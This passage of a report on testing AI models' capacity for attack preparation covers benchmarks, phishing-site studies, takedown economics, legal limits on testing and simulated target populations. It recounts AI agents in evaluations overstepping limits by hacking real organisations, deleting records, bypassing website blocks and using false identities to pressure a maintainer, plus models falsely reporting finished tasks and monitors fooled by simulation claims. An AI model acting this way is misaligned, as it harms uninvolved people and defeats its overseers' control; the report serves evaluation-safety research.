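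These are correlations, and a registrar that serves automated customers may differ from others in many ways. Nosyk says in *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* that no single feature is decisive and that extra checks may put off legitimate customers. Even so, a simulated market where every provider charges the same price and accepts everyone would leave out much of what seems to influence attackers.

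A realistic simulation also needs consequences for getting caught. DNSRF's *Bulk Registrations Uncovered* analyzed domains that customers bought in batches. If one domain was on a blocklist (a list of domains and internet addresses associated with abuse, which companies use to reject traffic), the analysis treated the rest of its batch as suspect. A simulated abuse team should likewise be able to investigate an attacker's other accounts after finding one.

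### RepliBench

The closest existing test of whether AI can acquire attack infrastructure is the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), built to find out whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help. Such a system would need to obtain computing power and money and keep its servers running, much as an attacker does.

RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks, which run in a closed environment with simulated cloud providers and payment companies where possible. (AISI's summary gives the number of individual tasks as both 65 and 86.) In one group, the model has to open an account with Amazon's cloud service and complete simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it has to use deception to pass a simple simulated identity check. In a third, it has to build a command-and-control system across several machines, but this tests only configuration because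 AISI supplies the machines and the specification.

AISI tested seven models. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when it attempted only the hardest versions. Models were good at navigating providers' websites and renting suitable servers, but all failed the identity check. AISI expected them to improve substantially on the identity check because better image generators had come out since the test.

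The scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 7% of attempts at each task would solve about half the tasks. Failed attempts have no consequences in this simulation, but a real provider might block an applicant after the second or third. The success rate on the first attempt is therefore more informative for acquisition.

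Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability. Models sometimes reported that they had finished a task without doing anything, and some identified the environment as simulated and then refused to continue. A model that refused for this reason might carry on with a real provider.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has newer results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at keeping access to their servers. This suggests that maintaining resources was harder for them than acquiring them, at least with simulated providers. The institute does not appear to have published RepliBench results for any model released in 2026, and current models would probably score higher.

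AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that a model that passes them might still fail in the real world. The benchmark was most useful when models did badly, since a model that can't open an account with a simplified provider is unlikely to open one with a real provider. As scores rise, the benchmark becomes less useful for judging whether real providers' checks would stop an attacker.

### Building a phishing website

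A website that imitates a real login page is another piece of attack infrastructure. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested whether 40 models could build one. They gave each model a picture of the same real website and five prompts, which produced 200 sets of code. They counted a site as a success if it ran on their computer without errors, then compared a screenshot of each working site with the original, pixel by pixel.

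Models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI produced a working site in 76 of 100 attempts. Meta's Llama models produced none in 25 attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen models produced five, all from one model. Part of this difference comes from the coding program the researchers used, which had built-in support for the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Some of the other models wrote code in the chat window instead of creating files. Many of the failed sites needed only small corrections.

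Malloy and Tegawende set the similarity score of the closest copy to 100% and that of the least similar to 0%, so a score of 100% does not mean that a site looked identical to the original. GPT-5-Codex scored 100%, but only two of its five sites worked. GPT-5.2-Codex did better overall, scoring 92% with all five sites working. Outside OpenAI's GPT-5 family, no model scored above 31%. Pixel comparison is a crude measure, because a good copy can lose many points for slightly misplaced text that a human visitor would not notice.

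The paper is inconsistent about refusals. It reports in its description of the method that no model refused, but in its results that two models did, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3. It gives both a success rate of 0%.

This study measures one piece of configuration. Malloy and Tegawende cite hosting costs as one reason attackers have not used tailored phishing websites more widely, but their models did not have to find a host or register a domain. The study also did not test whether anyone would believe the sites or how long they would stay online before a provider removed them.

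### If attackers can buy it ready-made

AI may add little here, because criminals can already rent what they need. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that rented services have reduced the skill a customer needs to almost zero. Criminals have also long bought domains in bulk. Interisle's *Criminal Abuse of Domain Names* found that they used registrars' bulk registration services, which require no AI.

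Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched cybercrime forum discussions for signs of change. Their main sample contained 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They found no market for AI services that set up servers or manage botnets, and they note that existing tools could already automate much of this work. Pre-made scripts still dominated. Anyone can join these forums, so more professional groups may behave differently, but the researchers would have expected at least some guides or services to appear on them.

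Renting infrastructure shifts the labour to the supplier. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020) describes suppliers spending much of their time on tedious maintenance, including reacting to bans from hosting companies. Hughes and colleagues consider automating such work a key obstacle to growth for many criminal businesses. When they extended their sample to July 2026, they found some discussion of AI agents, mostly for dull administrative and maintenance tasks. AI could therefore make infrastructure cheaper or more durable even if the supplier's customers never use a model. An uplift study that gave AI only to novice attackers would miss this effect.

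The bigger concern is that automated replacement would weaken takedowns, in which police or companies seize or disable criminal infrastructure. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly criminals recovered from two rounds of domain seizures. Both rounds targeted paid services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 services, of which 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized the domains of 11 services, and all of them returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Nine of those 11 had already come back once, which makes the full return rate less surprising.

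Operators in the second round had a working site a median of two hours after registering a new domain, down from eight in the first. Installing the site was therefore a small part of the delay. Some operators waited for days to see how the situation developed, and many bought a new domain only after the seizure, while others already had one. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a similar service that police shut down in December 2018. Its new domain, which had been registered in June and left unused, was among the million most popular websites within three days of the shutdown.

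The seizures did more damage by driving customers away. Vu and colleagues found that the replacement domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, and faster installation would not have brought those visitors back. The total number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks, perhaps because customers moved to new services. A phishing group is less exposed to this loss because it sends victims a link, so they don't need to remember an address. A takedown harms such a group mainly by making it spend time and money, and AI might reduce both.

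### Measuring the cost of replacement

To test whether AI makes takedowns less effective, a tester could build a simulated market of registrars, hosting companies and email services that charge different prices and run different checks on applicants. The model would have to keep a harmless test page online for 30 simulated days on a fixed budget, while a simulated abuse team kept blocking it. The tester would record the time and money needed to restore the page after each block, including what was spent on failed applications. These measurements fit those that Rodriguez and colleagues propose for AI's effect on the resources attackers need, such as completion time compared with a human or a conventional tool.

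The time to restore a set-up matters most when defenders act quickly. Suppose restoring the page takes 42 hours, only two of them technical work, roughly as in the second round of seizures.

| Time to restore | Share of time online if each block comes after five days | Share of time online if each block comes after five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 42 hours, without AI | 74% | 11% |
| 40 hours, if AI does the technical work instantly | 75% | 11% |
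| 2 hours, if AI removes every other delay | 98% | 71% |

Automating the technical work hardly helps the attacker, because it takes only two hours. The other 40 hours go on decisions, waiting and dealing with providers, and removing them would help a great deal. A test that supplied the model with working accounts would mainly measure how well it does the technical work.

Providers' checks also affect how much money AI saves. Suppose a replacement costs $55: $15 in fees and two hours of work at $20 an hour. If a model did the work for $1, the total would fall to $16. But if stricter checks meant that only one purchase in four survived, each working replacement would cost $64, more than the attacker paid before using AI.

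The tester should run the same test with a conventional script, a human administrator and a rented service at its market price. If the script or the rented service restored the page as quickly and cheaply as the model, the case that the model provides only a small uplift would be much stronger. If the model did far better, takedowns would probably become less effective. The results may depend on how strict the simulated providers are, so the tester should vary their strictness and publish every result. Real recovery times, like those reported by Vu and colleagues, could help check that the simulation is realistic.

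### Why a harmless live test can still hurt people

Testing on real providers would avoid having to guess how strict they are, and the test page could be harmless. But a tester can measure how an AI recovers from a block only if a block occurs, so a live test would have to trigger the defences that protect everyone else.

The test's internet addresses are likely to end up on blocklists. Hosting companies reuse addresses, so the next customer to receive one, perhaps a dentist's office, could find that other companies reject its email. Several customers may also share an address, and a block would then affect all of them. The new customer would not know why the address was listed, and getting it removed can take time.

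The test would also take up the time of providers' staff. If an abuse team spent half an hour investigating each of 200 test set-ups, it would have 100 fewer hours for real attacks. Warning the team in advance would save some of this time, but the team might then treat the test accounts differently, which would spoil the measurement.

Further problems arise when a domain resembles a real company's. Customers may reach it by mistyping the company's address, or send it confidential email. The company may pay lawyers to have the domain taken away, not knowing that a researcher owns it. When the registration expires, anyone can buy the domain, including a criminal, who would then receive any visitors and email it still attracts.

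A provider could agree to take part and accept the burden on its own staff, but it could not consent for the company whose name the domain imitates or for the next customer to receive a blocklisted address. It may also have no control over the organisations that maintain the blocklists.

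## Legal and ethical limits on testing against real targets

Professional penetration testers do much of what criminals do, but with the owner's permission. Anyone who tests an AI model on real organisations needs permission too. How hard that permission is to get depends on whether the model scans machines, profiles people or deceives them.

### Scanning and access

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. The Act does not define "without authorization", so courts have had to decide what the phrase covers.

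In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade him to use it for this purpose. The Court treated access as something a person either has or does not have, but left open whether only a technical barrier such as a password can deny access, or whether a written rule can too.

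hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that copying pages open to everyone probably does not breach the CFAA, because such pages have no gate. hiQ still lost in the end. A lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

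A website's owner can also withdraw permission. The law firm Jones Day (2026) cites Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it in a letter to stop. The company was liable even though Facebook's users had voluntarily given it their passwords.

A model that maps an organisation's exposed systems could move from lawful to unlawful behaviour within a single task. Reading the organisation's website is legally safe under hiQ. Querying a server to find out which services it runs is probably safe too, since any machine can send the query, although hiQ concerned web pages, not scanning. Trying a password is not safe without the owner's permission.

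In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use their findings mainly to make such systems safer. It might not apply to a tester who has a model scan strangers' servers to score the model, because the tester is studying the model rather than the servers. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a server's owner from suing.

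Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter. A person commits an offence by making a computer do anything with the intention of gaining access they know is unauthorised, even if they damage and copy nothing. Researchers have no special defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who keep to certain safeguards. If it were worded to protect people who find and report flaws, it might cover testers whose model maps exposed systems. It would be less likely to cover testers whose model ranks firms by how much ransom they would pay, because the ranking does not identify a flaw anyone could fix.

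### When a model does the accessing

Legislators wrote these laws with human intruders in mind. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point out that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They argue that a company could still be liable under the CFAA's provision on recklessly causing damage if it removes a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. They compare this to United States v. Morris (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

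The comparison with Morris is weaker than it looks, because the cited provision requires a person to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas a tester who believes that a model is confined to a closed network has no such intent. The argument is stronger against a tester who knowingly gives a model a hacking task and open internet access.

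Cohen and colleagues also note that an executive order of June 2026 told the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. They advise companies to record, before each test, which safeguards they are removing, how they will contain the model and who approved the decision.

Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act and asks when it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm. The basic offence requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. That knowledge would be hard to prove against a tester whose model accessed systems outside the test without being told to.

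American judges have begun to decide who is accessing a website when an AI agent visits it for a user. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes a ruling of 4 August 2026 in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when the agent shops for them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the website.

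Neither reading helps a company that tests models, because it writes the task, as a user would, and usually runs the model on servers it controls, which then contact the website. The ruling also leaves open what counts as permission. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the court looked at who had accessed the site, not at whether Perplexity was authorised to do so.

### Profiling people

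The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about living people even if they have made it public themselves. It covers a name on a company's staff page, but not facts purely about the company. If a tester listed a furniture importer's servers and turnover, the GDPR would therefore not apply, but it would if the tester added the name and habits of the importer's head of accounts.

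A tester in the EU needs a legal basis under the GDPR to have a model profile people, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people profiled. Legitimate interest is harder to establish when the profile imitates a fraudster's research. The GDPR can also apply to testers outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for scientific research, including privately funded research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, and they don't have to inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort. They still need a legal basis, and they must protect the data, collect only what is necessary for the study, and remove names wherever the study can be done without them.

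These conditions conflict with good scoring. A tester could choose twelve facts about each person in advance and delete everything else the model finds. This would follow the rule against collecting too much and still let the tester measure recall. But to count invented claims and mistaken identities, the tester has to keep and check every claim, including those about an unrelated person with the same name. Removing names doesn't help, because the test is whether the model connects facts to the right name.

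The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sex life. A model has to read a page to detect whether it contains such information. Restricting the model to professional websites would reduce the problem, but a real attacker would also read people's personal pages.

The United States has no comparable federal law, so researchers there have more freedom with public information. However, many websites' terms prohibit automated collection. Breaking those terms is mostly a contract issue, but hiQ's case shows it can be expensive. Opening accounts under invented names to see more of a website usually breaks its terms as well.

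### Deceiving people

A direct test of whether a profile would help an attacker deceive someone requires deceiving a real person. People behave differently when they know a fake email is coming, so an ethics board may let researchers conceal a study's purpose if the risk is small and the study could not work otherwise. The researchers normally explain the deception afterwards. The phishing experiments on volunteers and university staff made this compromise in different ways.

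American rules require ethics review for research that the federal government conducts or funds, and many universities apply them to all their research. An AI company that tests its own model with its own money often has no such duty. Even at a university, a study that only compiles public information about people may be exempt.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out ethical guidelines for research on computer systems. It keeps three principles from earlier guidelines on medical and behavioural research: respecting people's right to decide for themselves, weighing benefits against harms, and sharing the burdens of research fairly. It adds a fourth, respect for the law and the public interest. It also asks researchers to consider everyone their work might harm, including people they never deal with directly.

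In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether they would notice. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human subjects. The maintainers felt that the researchers had deceived them and wasted their time, and in April 2021 they banned contributions from the university. Under the Menlo Report's approach, the researchers would have had to count the loss of the maintainers' time and trust as a harm.

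Setting up attack infrastructure raises the same question about the staff of hosting companies and registrars. Giving them a false identity deceives people who have not agreed to take part, and obtaining a service that way may be fraud.

### Permission needs a named target

All these forms of permission come from a specific person or organisation that agrees to let a tester scan their network, profile them or send them a deceptive email. Target selection involves looking at many organisations before choosing a few, and the tester will never contact most of them. Attack surface mapping also raises a problem of permission, because a tester cannot ask a system's owner before knowing who the owner is. The model that confused Calder Stores with Calder Freight sent 24,000 requests to a company that had not given permission.

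Asking every firm for consent would not work well. Only about 6% of the small organisations that Gouda and colleagues emailed replied. If the same share of the 10,000 firms in the ransomware example agreed to a much more intrusive test, the tester would have about 600 firms, of which perhaps six would be viable targets. The model would choose one firm in fifty, or 12 in total. On average, random choice would find one viable firm in every eight tests of this size, and a ranker good enough to break even would find one in every four. The tester could not tell the two apart, because one set of consenting firms allows only one test.

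Firms that agree to be tested would differ from those that don't. A firm that answers an email asking for permission probably has someone in charge of security, which makes it a worse target for criminals than a firm that ignores the email.

In the United States, a tester could often lawfully use public information about all 10,000 firms without asking them. But the test would not show whether the model had chosen well, because nobody can find out which firms would pay a ransom without attacking them. It would also produce a list of promising victims, which criminals could use if it leaked.

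### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their tests had reached organisations that had not consented to them. OpenAI announced on 21 July that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Both companies' tests failed to isolate the models from the internet as intended.

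Anthropic's models were attempting capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, and the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Six runs, about one in 23,500, led to an intrusion. The intrusions harmed three organisations despite this low rate, because a developer runs so many tests. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

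The intrusions involved some of the pre-compromise work that closed tests leave out. In one task, the invented target shared its name with a real company's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company and attacked the real one instead, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. This was the same mistake as in the Calder Freight case, but the victim was real. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

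In another task, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on a public package registry, which required an account. It failed to obtain a phone number and had to look for an email service that would accept it, but it eventually opened the account. Fifteen real systems then installed the package. The real providers' checks delayed the model but did not stop it. One run is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but RepliBench could not have shown it, because its providers are simulated.

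An unreleased research model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. This resembles the ransomware group's choice among 10,000 firms. But we can't measure the model's skill from this incident, because nobody knows how many of the 9,000 were vulnerable or what they would have been worth to an attacker.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. In August it found a fourth case in transcripts that its search had missed, dating from January 2026 and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four cases.

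Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Telling a model that it is in a simulation is therefore not a safety measure, and may give it a reason to continue.

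AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had given its models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs behind these figures were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

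In the most serious case, an agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, set up accounts under several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The agent had deceived a real person, much as the Minnesota researchers had, but no human had planned the deception, so no ethics board had considered it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

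### California's lawsuit

A coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, saying the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and asking it to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it tested them. It alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged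 cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it, including technical reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support his point that OpenAI is not alone, but they are not evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

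The two companies also describe the harm differently. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if the agents read the datasets without changing them, but most customers would still consider their data affected.

Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he may not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to break into a computer. If the court accepts this approach, companies could be liable for badly contained tests even where the CFAA's intent requirement would protect them. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once for each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta sued, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI.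 But a court could count violations differently, and Bonta is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and orders that would change how OpenAI operates.

### New limits on internet access

Testers responded to the incidents by restricting internet access, which realistic tests of pre-compromise work often need. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving a model internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope as they happen. It says it accepted the risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

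Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the model has no internet access. Testers must check that the environment is sealed and that the task is solvable, since models given an impossible task often look for a way around it. Every prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because the statement "You do not have internet access" may be false.

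Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet, if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the July cases. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations testified to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them.

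Milder problems led to further limits in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

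These limits matter most for tests of OSINT, which need the public web. Even with an exception, the tester can't list the permitted websites in advance, because finding useful websites is part of the task. The tester could instead let the model read anything open to the public, but people disagree about what that includes.

### The Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics website. He said the website had repeatedly blocked the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the restrictions. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", but did not say what those actions were.

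*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) gives a different account. Reporters at The Record, the news site of the security company Recorded Future, examined archived copies of the portal's code. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but the portal also signed visitors in automatically as guests. Its code sent anyone who wanted the statistics to the part that needed no password, so the agent may have done what the portal directed it to. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

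Under the gates-up-or-down test in Van Buren, the agent's access was open if the archived code describes the whole incident, but closed if the agent got past blocks that had refused it. Australian law raises a similar question, since its basic offence concerns data restricted by an access control system. The archive is good evidence of how the portal worked, but it doesn't show what the agent did there. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published the agent's logs, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

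The dispute matters for OSINT tests because the agent appears to have been looking for information rather than trying to break in. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked the same group of agents to genuine attack techniques against other websites in May and June, and said the agents were attempting ordinary data retrieval at the time. A model given a harmless research task may therefore still break the law. A tester would need to decide beforehand what the model should do when a website refuses a request but leaves the same data open elsewhere. The cautious rule is to treat any refusal as final, but a model that follows it will find less than a real attacker would.

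### Lawful ways to test

Testers can still work with real targets in several ways, although each covers only part of what attackers do.

| Route | What a tester can measure | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted test with a threat-intelligence stage | Research on one organisation, mapping, and use of the results in a real attack | Choosing the organisation |
| Consenting volunteers | Accuracy of profiles | People who would not volunteer |
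| Bug-bounty programmes | Mapping and finding flaws in listed systems | Value to a criminal, and usually deception |
| Passive datasets | Interpreting records of many organisations | Whether the records are current and the weaknesses real |

The most realistic tests are the contracted ones that financial regulators have designed. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, a threat-intelligence provider researches a financial institution as an attacker would and reports on how someone might attack it. Professional testers then use the report to attack the institution's live systems. A small control team inside the institution supervises the test without telling the staff who defend the network. Under EU rules that took effect in 2025, important financial institutions must undergo such a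 test at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack.

An AI developer could have a model write a threat-intelligence report alongside the human provider's. The control team would know many of the right answers and could mark both reports claim by claim. If a different team of testers then worked from each report, comparing their results would also show whether better research led to a more successful attack.

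These tests start with a named institution, so they can't measure target selection. The institution can agree to a test of its own systems, but not on behalf of its suppliers. Its employees have not individually agreed to a model profiling them, so the GDPR still applies. The professional testers set up real domains and servers, but this is much easier for them than for criminals because they are legitimate companies and can give a provider a good reason for the request. Banks are also far better protected than small firms, and they rarely publish the results.

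Volunteers can consent to being profiled by a model and then correct the profile themselves, which makes scoring easy. Their consent does not cover the managers, colleagues and relatives who appear in the profile. People who guard their privacy are unlikely to volunteer, so the results will probably overstate what a model could find out about everyone else.

In a bug-bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays for those they report. Its rules, or scope, list the systems they may test. Most scopes rule out deceiving employees, and some restrict automated scanning. When the scope names every system, the model doesn't have to work out what the company owns. A few companies accept reports about anything they own, which would test whether the model can work that out, but a wrong guess would still send traffic to a stranger's systems.

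Bug bounties also allow a limited test of target selection. Hundreds of companies run them and publish what they pay. A tester could give a model a fixed budget, let it choose which programmes to work on, and compare its earnings with those from a random choice. Like a ransomware group, the model would have to judge which targets are likely to be profitable. But a bounty reflects what a flaw is worth to the company that fixes it, and a company that pays generous bounties may have few easy flaws left. The test would therefore not show whether the model could recognise a company that is rich, careless and likely to pay a ransom.

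Passive datasets contain information that others have already collected, such as device search engine records or archived web pages. The model sends nothing to the organisations it studies, so a tester can include thousands of them. The reporters who investigated the Medicare portal worked this way, and could study its code after the government took the website offline. The GDPR still covers any personal data in the records. The tester also can't confirm that a server is still running or that a weakness is real without contacting the machine, which again requires the owner's permission. A model could rank 10,000 real firms from such records, but the tester would know the right answer for all of them only if the firms were invented.

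## Simulated target populations

A simulated target population is a set of invented people or organisations that stands in for real victims. The tester decides the facts about each target in advance, so can mark every answer, and doesn't need anyone's consent because the targets are invented. It is hard to make them similar enough to real targets for the scores to be meaningful.

### Building the 10,000 firms

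In the ransomware example, the tester can treat a firm as viable if it has three hidden properties: it has a weakness the group could exploit, it has enough cash, and it would pay because it has no good backups. Suppose 10% of the firms have a weakness, 40% have the cash and 25% would pay. If these properties are independent, 1% of the firms, or 100, have all three.

Next, the tester gives the firms public traces that reveal the properties imperfectly.

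| Hidden property | Firms with it | Public trace | Firms with the property that show the trace | Other firms that show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable weakness | 1,000 | Outdated software in a database of exposed systems | 90% | 5% |
| Enough cash | 4,000 | Healthy published accounts | 80% | 20% |
| Would pay | 2,500 | Notice to customers about orders lost in a computer failure | 60% | 20% |

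The misleading traces have ordinary explanations. A firm may have fixed a flaw without changing the version number its server displays. Its accounts may be a year old, or it may have bought backups after losing the orders.

The tester can use these figures to calculate the best result any model could achieve. About 178 firms show all three traces, and about 43 of those are viable. A perfect ranker would list those 178 firms first and fill its other 22 places with firms that show outdated software and healthy accounts. That would add one or two viable firms, for a total of about 45. A ranker that used only the software records would find about 13 viable firms, and one that used only the accounts would find three or four, slightly too few to break even.

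The properties of real firms are probably correlated. For example, firms with more cash can afford better security, so fewer of them may have a weakness. A simulation that ignored this would include too many rich firms with weak security and make attacks look more profitable than they are.

The tester then adds decoys. If 100 ordinary firms became decoys that show all three traces, the proportion of firms with all three that are viable would fall from 24% to 16%. Each decoy needs a clue that a careful reader could find, such as a recent insolvency notice. Without one, the decoys would lower every model's score by the same amount without helping to measure skill. Some firms should also have contradictory traces, such as a website that lists 40 staff and accounts that list 12, and some should have names that are easy to confuse.

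The tester puts the simulated firms in a closed copy of the web, with company websites, a business register, local news, job advertisements and a search engine. Ten pages per firm would make 100,000 pages. The tester then scores the model's ranking of the firms against their hidden properties.

### Invented webs, people and companies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a population like this, but researchers have built many of its parts. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) contains four invented worlds, written by GPT-5, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, 43% of which are deliberately unreliable. The model under test can search and open the articles. Its 587 test questions have known answers and exclude any that GPT-5 could answer without searching.

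GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when one false article was put at the top of the first search results, although the true articles were still available. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, on a small sample of questions from one world. Current models would probably do better than GPT-5, but the size of the fall is a good reason to include decoys, because a model that ranks firms well when every page is accurate might do badly when a few are false.

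*ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) describes the largest resource for simulating people, a set of 100,000 invented adults with linked households, employers and past addresses. Relatives share surnames and homes, and old jobs and addresses remain on record after people move on, so a model might attach a fact to the wrong person.

Selvam and Ghosh used the population to test whether models can detect when the evidence is insufficient to identify someone. A model received two records and had to declare a match, declare no match, or refer the case to a human. When the evidence was complete, all three models were right at least 95% of the time. In 160 cases with insufficient evidence, Kimi K2.6 declared a match 38% of the time, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4 and under 1% for Grok 4.3. But GPT-5.4 also referred 80% of a group of 40 cases that it could have decided. With real people, a tester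 would often not know whether the evidence was sufficient, so could not distinguish excessive caution from good judgement.

Several projects have created fictional companies. *SentinelBench* (2026) has 100 people and 201 organisations and other entities whose details stay consistent across ten simulated websites. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes five fictional businesses whose records are linked in realistic ways, such as an insurance policy to its drivers and their claims. *LEGION* (2026) generates companies with hundreds of thousands of logged events, very few of them relevant to the task. It is meant for testing defenders' investigations, and its logs show a company from the inside, but a test of an attacker's search needs the same mixture of a few useful facts and a lot of clutter.

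### SynthPAI

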